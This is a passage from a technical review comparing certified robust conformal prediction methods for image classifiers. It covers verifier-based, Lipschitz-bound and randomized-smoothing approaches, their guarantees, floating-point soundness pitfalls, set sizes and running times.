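Massena and colleagues compared audits based on CROWN and on Lipschitz bounds. They calibrated ordinary sets on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, evaluated them on 5,000 others, and set δ to 0.0001. They repeated this for 20 random splits and plotted the average limits against the radius, with a band of one standard deviation. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the splits must share many of them. The band therefore probably understates how much the results would vary between independent datasets.

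The Lipschitz audit gave less pessimistic limits on worst-case coverage than the CROWN audit, but the two audits used different networks. CROWN was applied to the small network design that Jeary and colleagues had used, because its bounds take longer to compute and become looser on larger networks. The Lipschitz bounds were applied to a larger network, built and trained to be robust. The difference in results could therefore be due to the more robust network, tighter bounds, or both. The test also used ℓ2 perturbations, for which linear bounds such as CROWN's are especially loose.

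Attacking both networks with the same strong attack would help separate these causes, as it does for set size. Running a verifier on the Lipschitz network would compare the two kinds of bound directly, if the verifier could handle a network of that size.

Massena and colleagues also ran the audit on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but only with Lipschitz networks, because they could not compute the bounds for other models at that scale. For ImageNet, they used 15,000 images for calibration and 35,000 for evaluation.

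### Auditing the sets or enlarging them

Robust conformal prediction fixes the coverage and lets the set size vary, while an audit leaves the sets unchanged and reports their coverage, which may be too low to be useful. If a system must keep 90% coverage under attack, the operator has to enlarge the sets. An audit is the better choice when attacks are rare and large sets would be a nuisance in daily use, or when nobody can specify a radius in advance.

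The robust coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, whereas the audit applies to the threshold actually in use. The audit is wrong only if the evaluation sample is unrepresentative, which has probability at most δ. An operator can also audit a single class by counting only its examples. This can show that a rare class has much lower coverage than the average, although the smaller sample gives a weaker limit.

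An audit needs no verifier after deployment, but the operator has to repeat it whenever the network or the threshold changes. The evaluation data must also be clean and resemble the inputs the system will receive.

An operator can combine the two approaches by auditing the enlarged sets from robust calibration, since the argument works for any fixed threshold. The audit shows how their coverage declines beyond the radius they were built for. Trying several thresholds on the same evaluation sample and keeping the best one would repeat the mistake of treating a data-dependent choice as fixed. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds corrects this. For the 5,000 images in the table, choosing among ten thresholds would lower the limit by only about 0.2 percentage points.

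## Randomized smoothing and what each guarantee rests on

Randomized smoothing requires only the network's outputs, whereas verifiers and Lipschitz-bounded networks depend on knowledge of its internals. Smoothing replaces the score with an average that changes slowly as the input changes, however the network behaves. A computer can usually only estimate this average, and most work on smoothing since 2022 deals with that problem.

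### Averaging the score over noise

Gendler and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the input many times, compute the ordinary score for each noisy copy, and average the results. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, so does their average p, and a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can raise it to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

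The formula comes from comparing two noise distributions with the same shape, one centred on the clean input and the other on the perturbed one. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 that average p over the first distribution, the one with the highest average over the second is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. For that function, moving the centre by ε towards the boundary gives the expression above. The expression doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. It also holds when the score is discontinuous, which is why smoothing can handle rank-based scores.

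Randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP) uses Φ⁻¹(p) as its score. This score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any network, so a perturbation of size at most ε changes it by at most ε/σ. The margin is constant, as in lip-rcp, and the method adds ε/σ to the calibration threshold.

Suppose label A has an average score of 0.690 and calibration gives a threshold of 0.55, both before the inverse normal transform. If ε/σ is 0.25, the threshold rises to Φ(0.126 + 0.25) = 0.646, and A stays out of the set. If ε/σ is 0.5, it rises to 0.734 and A is included.

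More noise reduces the margin, but it also makes the images harder to classify. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* found that weaker noise gave smaller sets at small radii, but the sets grew faster as the radius increased. The proof treats the network as a black box, but the sets are useful only if the network classifies noisy images well. Gendler and colleagues found that classifiers that do this poorly often gave large, uninformative sets. To improve accuracy under noise, one can train the network on noisy images or put a denoising model in front of it.

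### The missing correction

RSCP's theorem applies to the exact average, but its algorithm estimates that average by sampling. Gendler and colleagues left bounding the estimation error to future work, so their guarantee does not cover the sets the algorithm returns.

Yan and colleagues closed this gap with RSCP+, which treats the sampled average itself as the score. Random scores are allowed in conformal prediction as long as the calibration and test scores remain exchangeable. The remaining task is to relate the sampled average at the perturbed input to the one at the clean input, and the proof does this in three steps:

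1. The exact average at the perturbed input is at least the sampled one minus b.
2. The exact average at the clean input can be lower than that only by the amount that smoothing allows.
3. The sampled average at the clean input is at least the exact one minus b.

The term b comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of N independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expectation:

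b = √( ln(1/β) / 2N )

The first and third steps each fail with probability at most β. RSCP+ therefore takes the threshold at level 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α.

With 1,024 samples and β = 0.001, b is 0.058. For a 90% target, the calibration level rises only to 90.2%, so the extra chance of failure costs little. The width b costs much more, because it enters twice. In the example with ε/σ = 0.25, a threshold of 0.55 now admits every label whose sampled average is at most

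Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.55 + 0.058) + 0.25 ) + 0.058 = 0.758

Label A, with 0.690, was excluded under RSCP but is included under RSCP+.

If the threshold plus b reaches 1, the argument of Φ becomes infinite and the prediction set is trivial, meaning it contains every label. With 1,024 samples, this happens at any threshold of 0.942 or more, which classifiers with many labels and modest accuracy often need. A threshold of 0.974 would require more than 5,100 samples per input to avoid a trivial set. Yan and colleagues got trivial sets when they applied RSCP+ without further changes, although they note that a sharper inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound, can help considerably on ImageNet.

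They also propose two ways to shrink the sets, a training method and a post-training transformation of the base score. Adding a margin M to the threshold raises coverage by roughly M times the density of calibration scores near the threshold, so spreading those scores out limits the increase. Stretching the smoothed score directly would break its Lipschitz bound, so the transformation is applied before smoothing. It replaces each base score with its rank among held-out examples and then applies a sigmoid. This preserves the order of the scores, so ordinary prediction sets stay the same. Jeary and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees smaller robust sets, and that the result depends on how well the held-out examples represent the calibration data.

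### Using more than the average

CAS, the method in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, gets a tighter bound from the same noisy copies by using the whole distribution of their scores. Suppose half the copies give a label a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, so the average is 0.7. With ε/σ = 0.5, the lower bound based on the average alone is 0.510, because it must hold even for a score that jumps between 0 and 1. Using the distribution raises the bound to about 0.66, because no copy scores below 0.6 and the share scoring 0.8 can fall no lower than Φ(−0.5) = 0.309. CAS divides the range of scores into bins and applies this reasoning to the share below each bin's edge.

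CAS also corrects for sampling differently from RSCP+. It sets aside a total error probability η, splits it evenly between the bounds on the n calibration scores and the estimates for the test input's labels, and calibrates at α − η. With 1,000 calibration examples and η = 0.01, each calibration bound may fail with probability at most 0.000005. The inequality that CAS uses for distributions then allows an error of about 0.025 in every share with 10,000 samples, or 0.077 with 1,024. In a CIFAR-10 test where an attacker could alter every calibration image by up to 0.25 in ℓ2, this correction raised the average set size from 4.48 to 7.32 of the ten labels.

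BinCP, by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, tests whether a label's score on each noisy copy is at most a cutoff τ, and includes the label in the ordinary set if at least a share p of the copies pass. The user can fix either p or τ and calibrate the other. Because BinCP compares every label and every input with the same p, it needs only one bound to be robust, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration or test example. With p = 0.6 and ε/σ = 0.5, an attack can reduce a passing share of 0.6 to no less than Φ(0.253 − 0.5) = 0.403, so the robust set includes every label for which at least 40.3% of the copies pass.

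Binary answers also need fewer samples, because the binomial distribution gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence limits for the share of copies that accept a label. If all 150 copies accept it, the true share is at least 95.5%, with an error probability of 0.001, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives only 84.8%. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski get useful sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 samples, while the sets from CAS grow considerably with fewer than 2,000 samples. Binary answers also remove the need for a bounded base score.

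### Certifying the coverage instead of the score

RCP1, from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, adds noise once to each calibration input and once to the test input. It then runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy inputs at a higher coverage level, without computing averages.

For a given test image, threshold and true label, let c be the probability over the test noise that the set contains the label. This is the average of a function that is 1 when the label is covered and 0 when it is not, so the smoothing formula applies, and an attack can reduce c to no less than

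Φ( Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ )

Conformal prediction controls only the average of c over images, so the argument also relies on the expression above being convex in c. Convexity means that the expression's average over images is at least its value at the average c. For example, ordinary coverage is 90% if half the images have c = 1 and the other half c = 0.8. With ε/σ = 0.5, the bound is then 1 for the first half and 0.634 for the second, or 81.7% overall. If all images have c = 0.9, the bound is 78.3%, and this lower figure holds for any mixture with the same average.

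To guarantee 90% under attack, RCP1 has to start from

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5 ) = Φ(1.782) = 0.963

and therefore takes the threshold at about the 96.3% quantile of the noisy calibration scores. No sampling correction is needed, because nobody estimates c.

The required level approaches 100% quickly as the radius grows. At ε/σ = 1.5 it is about 99.7%, and a finite threshold at that level requires more than 350 calibration examples. This probably explains why RCP1 returned all ten labels for every CIFAR-10 image at a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.5, since its calibration sets in that experiment had only about 200 images.

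RCP1's guarantee is also weaker than those of the other methods. With the other methods, if the set for the clean input contains the label, so does the robust set for the perturbed input, apart from a small chance of sampling error. RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker who knows it can break the coverage. RCP1's sets also vary more from one draw to the next than BinCP's sets with 150 samples. This matters if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one failure. If each set contains the true label with probability 0.95, the chance that 50 independent sets all contain it is below 8%.

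### Is smoothing limited to ℓ2 and classification?

Jeary and colleagues say that smoothing methods support only ℓ2 perturbations and classification, and present VRCP as the first method to go beyond both. Their description fits RSCP and RSCP+, whose theorems are for ℓ2 balls and whose experiments are on image classification. Like lip-rcp's guarantee, these theorems also cover ℓ1 balls of the same radius. Later smoothing methods don't fit the description. CAS, which Jeary and colleagues mention in a footnote as work from the same time that they could not yet obtain, covers binary data and graphs. For these it flips entries at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, and the attacker may add and delete a limited number of entries.

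BinCP supports ℓ1 perturbations by using noise that takes few enough values to evaluate them all, so the average is exact and needs no sampling correction. RCP1 extends a general smoothing recipe to other norms and tests it on ℓ1 with uniform noise.

RCP1 applies to regression too, because its proof uses only whether the true outcome is covered. With conformalized quantile regression, RCP1 would feed the noisy input to the network and widen the predicted interval by the threshold at the higher level. RSCP and CAS, which average scores, would be harder to use because they need bounded scores, and prediction errors usually have no upper limit.

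VRCP's remaining advantage is against ℓ∞ perturbations. None of the five smoothing papers reports experiments with them on images, and as with lip-rcp, an ℓ2 guarantee can replace an ℓ∞ one only at small radii. Smoothing could easily cover Jeary and colleagues' ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 on CIFAR-10. At the benchmark radius of 8/255, however, ε/σ would be about 3.5 even with σ = 0.5, so RCP1 would have to calibrate at a level above 99.9999%.

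### What each bound assumes

| | Verified bound | Smoothed bound |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights, and support for every layer | Outputs only |
| Model covered | The network itself | The network combined with noise |
| Random sampling | None | Usually needed |
| What the attacker may know | Everything | Everything except the noise for the current query |
| Main technical risk | Rounding errors and bugs in the verifier | Missing corrections and noise that an attacker can predict |

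A verifier has to model every operation in the network, so a new kind of layer may need new code. Zargarbashi and colleagues stress that smoothing avoids this and works even for a model accessible only through an online interface. The operator still has to control the inputs and run the model on noisy copies of them. The certificate covers only the smoothed model, so a company that deploys the original network loses the guarantee.

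Both approaches guarantee coverage only with some probability. Even if a verifier bounds every score with certainty, prediction sets can miss the true label for up to 10% of inputs at a 90% target. A smoothed bound that fails with probability 0.002 adds little to that error, and the operator can subtract that probability from α in advance. The stronger argument for deterministic bounds is that, once a verified threshold is in place, the prediction sets contain no randomness for an attacker to predict or exploit by resubmitting an image. A sampled bound is valid only if the attacker chooses the perturbation before the noise is drawn. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that drawing fresh noise for every query is enough, so the operator need not keep a seed secret afterward, but a predictable random number generator would let the attacker anticipate the noise.

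Massena and colleagues cite theoretical work indicating that the radii smoothing can certify shrink greatly as the input dimension grows, a possible disadvantage that the table leaves out. But they also note that verifiers' running time grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers, which pushes users towards loose, incomplete verifiers.

### When a sound verifier gives a wrong bound

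RSCP's proof was about an exact average that its program did not compute. Verifiers have a similar gap, because their proofs concern real numbers and computers round. A single-precision number has 24 binary digits, so each operation can be wrong by a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This is normally harmless, but large numbers that cancel can magnify it. Consider an invented neuron that computes

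2²⁴ + s − 2²⁴

where s is 1 if an image contains a certain pattern and 0 otherwise. Working from left to right in single precision, the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, and the result is always 0. If it cancels the two large numbers first, the result is s. A verifier that adds in the first order would conclude that the neuron never does anything, while a machine that adds in the second order would react to the pattern.

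Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding in this way to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. Adding tiny random changes to the weights stopped their attack, but they expected others to be possible. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verification can also fail on a normally trained network. They found images that a complete verifier had declared robust although a successful perturbation existed inside the ball. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

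If the verifier's bound on the true label's score is wrong for a share g of test examples, the prediction sets' coverage under attack is still at least 1 − α − g, because the proof of robust inference still applies to the other examples. The same guarantee holds for robust calibration if one procedure computes all the bounds, since the certified scores are then exchangeable whether or not they are correct.

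However, only robust inference lets the attacker choose the centre of the ball that the verifier checks. The attacker can then search for inputs where the verifier fails, so g has to count every example for which such an input exists. Robust calibration runs the verifier only on clean calibration images that the attacker did not choose. This protects against someone who tampers with inputs, but not against a supplier who builds the network to mislead the verifier.

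### Outward rounding, checkable proofs and tests

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up after each operation, so that the interval always contains the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that this is not enough, because the deployed network rounds as well. Its actual output can lie outside correct bounds on the exact output, and may depend on the precision and order of operations on a particular machine. The paper presents networks that detect these details and change their behaviour accordingly, and they misled every verifier tested.

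One can widen the bounds to allow for the network's rounding too. For a sum of n products w_i·x_i, a standard estimate that holds for any order of addition puts the error at no more than about

n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × Σ|w_i·x_i|

With 3,072 inputs, this estimate is 0.00018 times the sum of the absolute values, which is small for an ordinary first layer. For the neuron above, it is about 6, so with the widened bounds, the neuron would no longer appear to be always 0. A verifier would have to carry these errors through every layer, and they grow quickly at lower precision. If a machine also accumulates its sums in 16-bit half precision, the factor 0.00018 becomes 1.5 and the estimate is too large to be useful.

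Checkable proofs help with programming errors. Linear bound propagation suits them because any slope between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a valid bound. The verifier can use complicated software to find good values, then pass them to a short checking program that recomputes the bound once with exact fractions or outward rounding. If the verifier split the problem into parts, the checker also has to confirm that the parts cover the whole ball. An error in the search can then only loosen the bound. The checker cannot detect a mistake made before verification, such as scaling the pixels differently from the deployed system.

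Testing a verifier can expose bugs but can't rule them out. Good tests are hard to design, because when a verifier reports that a property holds and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the result is correct. SoundnessBench, a 2024 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, addresses this problem with networks trained to contain known counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. Any result that reports such a case as safe must be wrong, and the benchmark revealed bugs in established tools.

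An operator can similarly check that every score an attack finds inside a ball lies between the certified best-case and worst-case scores. One clear violation proves that something is wrong. Measuring coverage is a much less sensitive test. In Jeary and colleagues' ℓ2 test on CIFAR-10, robust calibration had 99.5% coverage under attack, with a target of 90%, so a fault could have removed the true label from another 9% of the sets without bringing coverage below the target.

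## Set size and running time compared

Each certified method reaches its coverage target if its bounds are sound, so the choice between methods depends mostly on how many labels the sets contain and how long they take to compute. The papers disagree about which method does best. Each reports that its own method beats earlier ones, usually on networks that suit it, so the networks, radii and noise levels matter as much as the reported results.

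### Verification on small image networks

Jeary and colleagues compared VRCP with RSCP+, the smoothing method that corrects for sampling error, at a coverage target of 90%. They calibrated on 4,500 images, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over 50 random splits. They attacked the test images with projected gradient descent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. RSCP+ averaged over 1,024 noisy copies of each image. The table gives the average number of labels per set, with coverage in brackets.

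| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.72 (87.8%) | 6.70 (89.0%) | 38.2 (88.6%) |
| Robust inference | 4.45 (98.6%) | 22.5 (97.1%) | 72.5 (95.8%) |
| Robust calibration | 5.02 (99.5%) | 23.7 (98.3%) | 77.8 (96.5%) |
| RSCP+ with score transformation | 8.36 (98.3%) | 26.4 (92.5%) | 90.6 (93.1%) |
| RSCP+ | 10 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 200 (100%) |

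Robust inference made the sets 2.6 times as large as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, 3.4 times on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 times on TinyImageNet. That is a large increase for restoring at most 2.2 percentage points of coverage, although a stronger attack might have reduced the ordinary sets' coverage further.

Protection against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.001 on CIFAR-10 increased set size much less. Ordinary sets averaged 1.74 labels, compared with 2.26 for robust inference and 2.34 for robust calibration. The test excluded RSCP+ because its guarantee is for ℓ2 attacks.

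### Splits with trivial sets

The averages for RSCP+ with the score transformation do not represent a typical run, because the results depend on which 500 held-out images the transformation uses. According to Jeary and colleagues, the prediction sets were quite reasonable when those images happened to suit the transformation, and contained every label when they did not.

Their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. On CIFAR-100, the average was 26.4 ± 9.7 labels over 50 splits, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 labels between splits. Suppose that each split gave either all 100 labels or one typical smaller number. The published figures then fit about 9 trivial splits, with about 10 labels per set in the other 41. The same calculation for the three collections gives:

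| Data | Trivial splits out of 50 | Labels per set in the other splits | Robust inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 37 | about 3.5 | 4.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | about 9 | about 10 | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet | about 15 | about 43 | 72.5 |

This is an inference from the averages, and Jeary and colleagues do not report it. But the coverage figures, which the calculation did not use, fit it well. They imply coverage of 90% to 93% in the non-trivial splits, and the predicted spread between splits agrees with the published spread.

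When the transformation worked, smoothing probably gave smaller sets than VRCP on all three datasets. VRCP's advantage was that it never failed completely. Even the average set sizes are not clearly different on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the smoothing method's wide confidence intervals include both VRCP results. An operator can't redraw the split until the sets look useful, because the coverage proof does not allow choosing the threshold after seeing the data.

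### Seconds per image

Jeary and colleagues measured running times on a server with one NVIDIA A40 GPU. α-CROWN took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on CIFAR-100. Computing the smoothed scores took about 0.09 seconds per image on either dataset. On TinyImageNet they used plain CROWN, which took about 0.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.24 seconds for smoothing.

Robust calibration on CIFAR-100 takes nine hours, at 7.2 seconds for each of the 4,500 calibration images, while smoothing the same images takes about seven minutes. However, robust calibration adds no time to later predictions, whereas smoothing adds 0.09 seconds to each one. The total times are equal after about 355,000 predictions on CIFAR-100 and about 20,000 on CIFAR-10. Robust inference on CIFAR-100 takes about 80 times as long per prediction as smoothing.

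The CIFAR-100 network has only one more convolutional layer than the CIFAR-10 network (three instead of two), but computing its bounds took 14 times as long. This is probably partly because it has 100 outputs to bound instead of 10. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that for large networks, complete verifiers would be too slow and the bounds from incomplete ones would be too loose to be useful.

### Lipschitz bounds on larger networks

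Massena and colleagues repeated the ℓ2 comparison with the same split sizes and 25 random splits. Their method, lip-rcp, gave smaller sets than every competitor on all three datasets, with coverage closer to 90%. In their CIFAR-10 test with the sigmoid score, robust sets averaged 1.72 labels, as small as the non-robust sets on Jeary and colleagues' network.

Two more tests go beyond small networks. The first compared lip-rcp with the smoothing method CAS on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.02, without VRCP, which could not be run at that scale. The second ran lip-rcp, CAS and CROWN on the same CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.03. CAS used 1,024 noisy copies in both tests.

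| Test | Method | Labels per set | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | lip-rcp | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 s per image |
| ImageNet | CAS | 1,000 | 100% | 7.9 s per image |
| Shared CIFAR-10 network | lip-rcp | 1.89 | 92.8% | 10 s per run |
| Shared CIFAR-10 network | CAS | 2.30 | 94.6% | 2,615 s per run |
| Shared CIFAR-10 network | VRCP with CROWN | – | – | Out of memory |

On ImageNet, CAS was so slow that Massena and colleagues ran it on only 500 images, compared with 50,000 for lip-rcp. The smaller sample doesn't explain the gap, because lip-rcp gave 118.5 labels when it was also run on 500 images. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also got trivial sets from CAS on ImageNet at a 90% target, even with 2,000 noisy copies and a network trained on noisy images. They suspect that the sampling correction becomes too large when it has to cover 1,000 labels.

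However, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own smoothing method, BinCP, works better than CAS on ImageNet, where it needs a much smaller correction and gives useful sets. Massena and colleagues mention BinCP but do not test it, so their finding that lip-rcp beats CAS on ImageNet does not show that it beats smoothing in general.

The shared network makes the comparison cleaner, because differences in accuracy between networks cannot affect the result. The network still favours lip-rcp, because it is a 1-Lipschitz network, with 10.7 million parameters, designed for the kind of bound that lip-rcp uses. Massena and colleagues note that they did not tune the noise for CAS, and that doing so could improve its sets. Most of the 260-fold difference in running time would remain after tuning, because CAS passes 1,024 copies of each image through the network.

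CROWN ran out of memory on graphics processors with 24 gigabytes each, half the memory of the one Jeary and colleagues used. As a result, no one has yet tested whether a verifier or a Lipschitz constant gives smaller sets on the same network.

### How small the perturbations are

The radii in all these tests are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.03 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each of its 3,072 values by about 0.14 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A change of 0.02 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 ImageNet image alters each value by about 0.013 grey levels.

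An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so an attacker who has to submit such a file at the resolution the network uses can't make fractional changes. A change of one level in each of k numbers has an ℓ2 length of √k/255. At a radius of 0.03, the attacker can therefore change at most 58 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by one level each. At a radius of 0.02, the limit is 26 of the roughly 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet image.

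The ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level. The ball around a stored image therefore contains no other image that a file could hold, so an attacker who can only alter the file has no allowed change to make. Guarantees at this radius matter only if the attacker can change pixel values after the system decodes the file, or if the inputs have finer steps than ordinary images.

### Accuracy, noise and attack strength

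Jeary and colleagues kept their networks small so that the verifier could handle them. The networks correctly classify 76.5% of CIFAR-10 images, 55.7% of CIFAR-100 images and 29.7% of TinyImageNet images. Massena and colleagues ran VRCP on a network of the same small design, as they did with CROWN in their audit, but ran lip-rcp and CAS on bigger ones, so their main comparison is between combinations of a method and a network. This comparison is useful to an operator who can train a new network, but it does not show which method computes tighter bounds.

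Both papers set the standard deviation of the smoothing noise to twice the radius. This keeps ε/σ at 0.5, so the margin stays large however small the attack is. In the earlier RSCP+ example, with a threshold of 0.55 and 1,024 samples, the prediction set at this ratio includes every label with an average score up to 0.839. Doubling the noise would lower this limit to 0.758, if the network still classified the noisier images equally well.

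That condition is hard to meet with a network trained only on clean images, and Jeary and colleagues did not train on noise. At a radius of 0.03, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06, or about 15 grey levels in each pixel value. The smoothing methods therefore had both a large margin and noise that the network had not been trained on. The comparison is a reasonable test of how to protect an existing network, but it understates what smoothing can do with a network trained on noise.

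Massena and colleagues tried one network trained on noisy images, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. With 64 copies per image, CAS still returned all ten labels for every test image. CAS is known to need far more copies than that, so the result mainly confirms that it takes a long time to run.

The ℓ∞ attack also used too large a step. The step of 1/255 is nearly four times the radius of 0.001, so if the attack used the usual update, which moves every pixel value by the same amount, each step overshoots the ball. Clipping then puts the image at a corner of the ball, so the attack can only reach corners. This probably matters little, because a network is close to linear over such a small ball, and a linear function has its worst point at a corner. At most, the measured 87.2% coverage of the ordinary sets is slightly too high.

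### Results at larger radii

Smoothing papers usually report results at much larger radii. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* contrasts its radius of 0.25 with the 0.02 typical of verification and Lipschitz bounds. An ℓ2 change of 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each colour value of each pixel by a little over one grey level. This change is still invisible, but an attacker could save it in an ordinary image file.

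Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared BinCP with CAS on networks trained on noisy images, using 2,000 noisy copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. BinCP gave smaller sets on CIFAR-10 at a 90% target and on ImageNet at 85%. They lowered the ImageNet target because CAS returns all the labels at 90%. The difference shrinks as the number of copies grows. BinCP's advantage on ImageNet comes almost entirely from its smaller sampling correction, since the two methods' sets are about equally large when both omit the correction, although omitting it invalidates the guarantee.

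On ImageNet, RCP1 used one noisy copy of each image and produced sets about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. RCP1 saves the most time when the model is large. In one pipeline, a diffusion model removes the added noise and a vision transformer then classifies the image. On an H100 graphics processor, this pipeline took 2 minutes 46 seconds to process 5,000 ImageNet images with one copy each, and 5 hours 55 minutes with 128 copies each. One pass through it also takes less time than BinCP's many passes through a smaller ResNet, so an operator can use a better model with RCP1 and still finish sooner.

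Larger radii are possible with smoothing, but not always with informative sets, as RCP1's trivial sets on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 show.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski observe that VRCP, Jeary and colleagues' method, produces larger sets than BinCP even though its radius is about ten times smaller. They suggest that randomization may inherently help robustness. BinCP's better network could also explain the difference, since BinCP ran on a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images and VRCP ran on a network with two convolutional layers.

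A direct comparison at small radii has the same problem. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reports smaller CIFAR-10 sets for smoothing than for VRCP and lip-rcp, at coverage targets of 90% and 95%. But its smoothing results use a vision transformer that classifies 97.9% of clean images correctly. With this classifier, a single label per image already gives more than 95% coverage on clean data, so small sets were to be expected. Smoothing does have the practical advantage that it can use this model without modification, which neither VRCP nor lip-rcp can do.

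Average set size can also mislead when there are many labels. The same paper gives the example of a method that returns one label for half of the ImageNet images and all 1,000 for the rest. Its average is about 500 labels, yet it is more useful than a method that always returns 100. The paper therefore also reports the share of sets with fewer than five labels, and checks that these small sets still reach their coverage. Massena and colleagues give only the average of 111 labels for lip-rcp on ImageNet. That average could come from many small sets and some huge ones, or from sets that all have about 111 labels.

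No one appears to have published prediction sets from a verifier for attacks on test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 or more. Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work. In their closest experiment, an attacker alters calibration images by up to 0.25. With 50 of 4,750 images altered, a safe threshold raised the average set size from 2.07 to 2.19 labels. This problem is much easier because about 99% of the calibration scores stay the same and the test images are clean.

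### Current certification costs on ImageNet

Work on certifying single labels gives a better idea of what is possible at larger radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare ways to certify that an attack cannot change the label a network predicts for an ImageNet image.

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 56.1% | 2,000 |
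| Proxy certificate, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 48.5% | 51 |
| LipNeXt, about 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 41.2% | 1 |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 47.6% | 2,000 |
| Proxy certificate, ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 28.0% | 51 |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 41.1% | 2,000 |

The proxy certificate is the paper's own proposal. It approves a prediction if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cutoff, which is calibrated with a method related to conformal prediction. Choosing the label takes another 50 passes. The proxy needs fewer passes than the full smoothing certificate, but its guarantee is weaker. On average, for up to 5% of future inputs, the proxy may approve a prediction that an attack has changed. At a radius of 0.14, the measured upper estimate of this error was 2.29%. An operator who wants to certify more images can run the full smoothing certificate whenever the proxy rejects a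 prediction. This takes an average of 829 passes per image at that radius.

The other methods in the table certify each image individually, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with the proxy's. Smoothing certified about as many images at a radius of 0.75 as LipNeXt did at 0.14, so it has a large lead on ImageNet when there is enough computing time, at least for single labels. If there is time for only one pass, LipNeXt is the strongest listed method that gives a guarantee for each image.

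These results don't directly determine set sizes, because a method that fails to certify the top label may still produce a set of two or three labels, or one of hundreds. But LipNeXt certified more than 40% of the images at seven times the radius that Massena and colleagues used on ImageNet, so lip-rcp would probably give useful sets on this network at radii larger than 0.02.

### Choosing a method

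The papers use different processors, so running times can be compared only within a paper. The choice of method depends partly on whether the operator can train a new network. VRCP makes most sense for a small existing network, especially under ℓ∞ perturbations. Lip-rcp is preferable for small ℓ2 perturbations when retraining is possible. At larger ℓ2 radii, only smoothing methods have published prediction sets, and the choice between RCP1 and BinCP depends on how many forward passes the operator can run.

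The table lists radii with published results, except in the last row. Radii for images assume pixel values from 0 to 1. "Extra time" excludes training.

| Norm and radius | Model | Extra time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ up to 0.001, or ℓ2 up to 0.03, fixed in advance | Existing network with a few convolutional layers | Minutes to hours before deployment, none afterwards | VRCP, robust calibration |
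| The same, but the radius varies between inputs | Existing network with a few convolutional layers | 0.2 to 7 seconds per image | VRCP, robust inference |
| ℓ∞ of 0.01 to 0.04 on a few numerical inputs, for regression | Network with about three layers | One run of CROWN per calibration example or per prediction | VRCP, either variant |
| ℓ2 of 0.02 to 0.03 | New Lipschitz-bounded network, up to ImageNet scale | Almost none | lip-rcp |
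| ℓ2 or ℓ1 of about 0.25 | Any size, if the model copes with noise | Almost none, apart from any denoising | RCP1 |
| ℓ2 or ℓ1 of about 0.25, with more stable sets | Any size, if the model copes with noise | About 150 passes per image on CIFAR-10, more on ImageNet | BinCP |
| A few added or deleted entries in binary data | Any size, if the model copes with randomly flipped entries | Up to about 2,000 passes per input | BinCP |
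| ℓ∞ of 2/255 or more on images | Network with certified training | Possibly many minutes per image | VRCP with branch and bound, so far untested |
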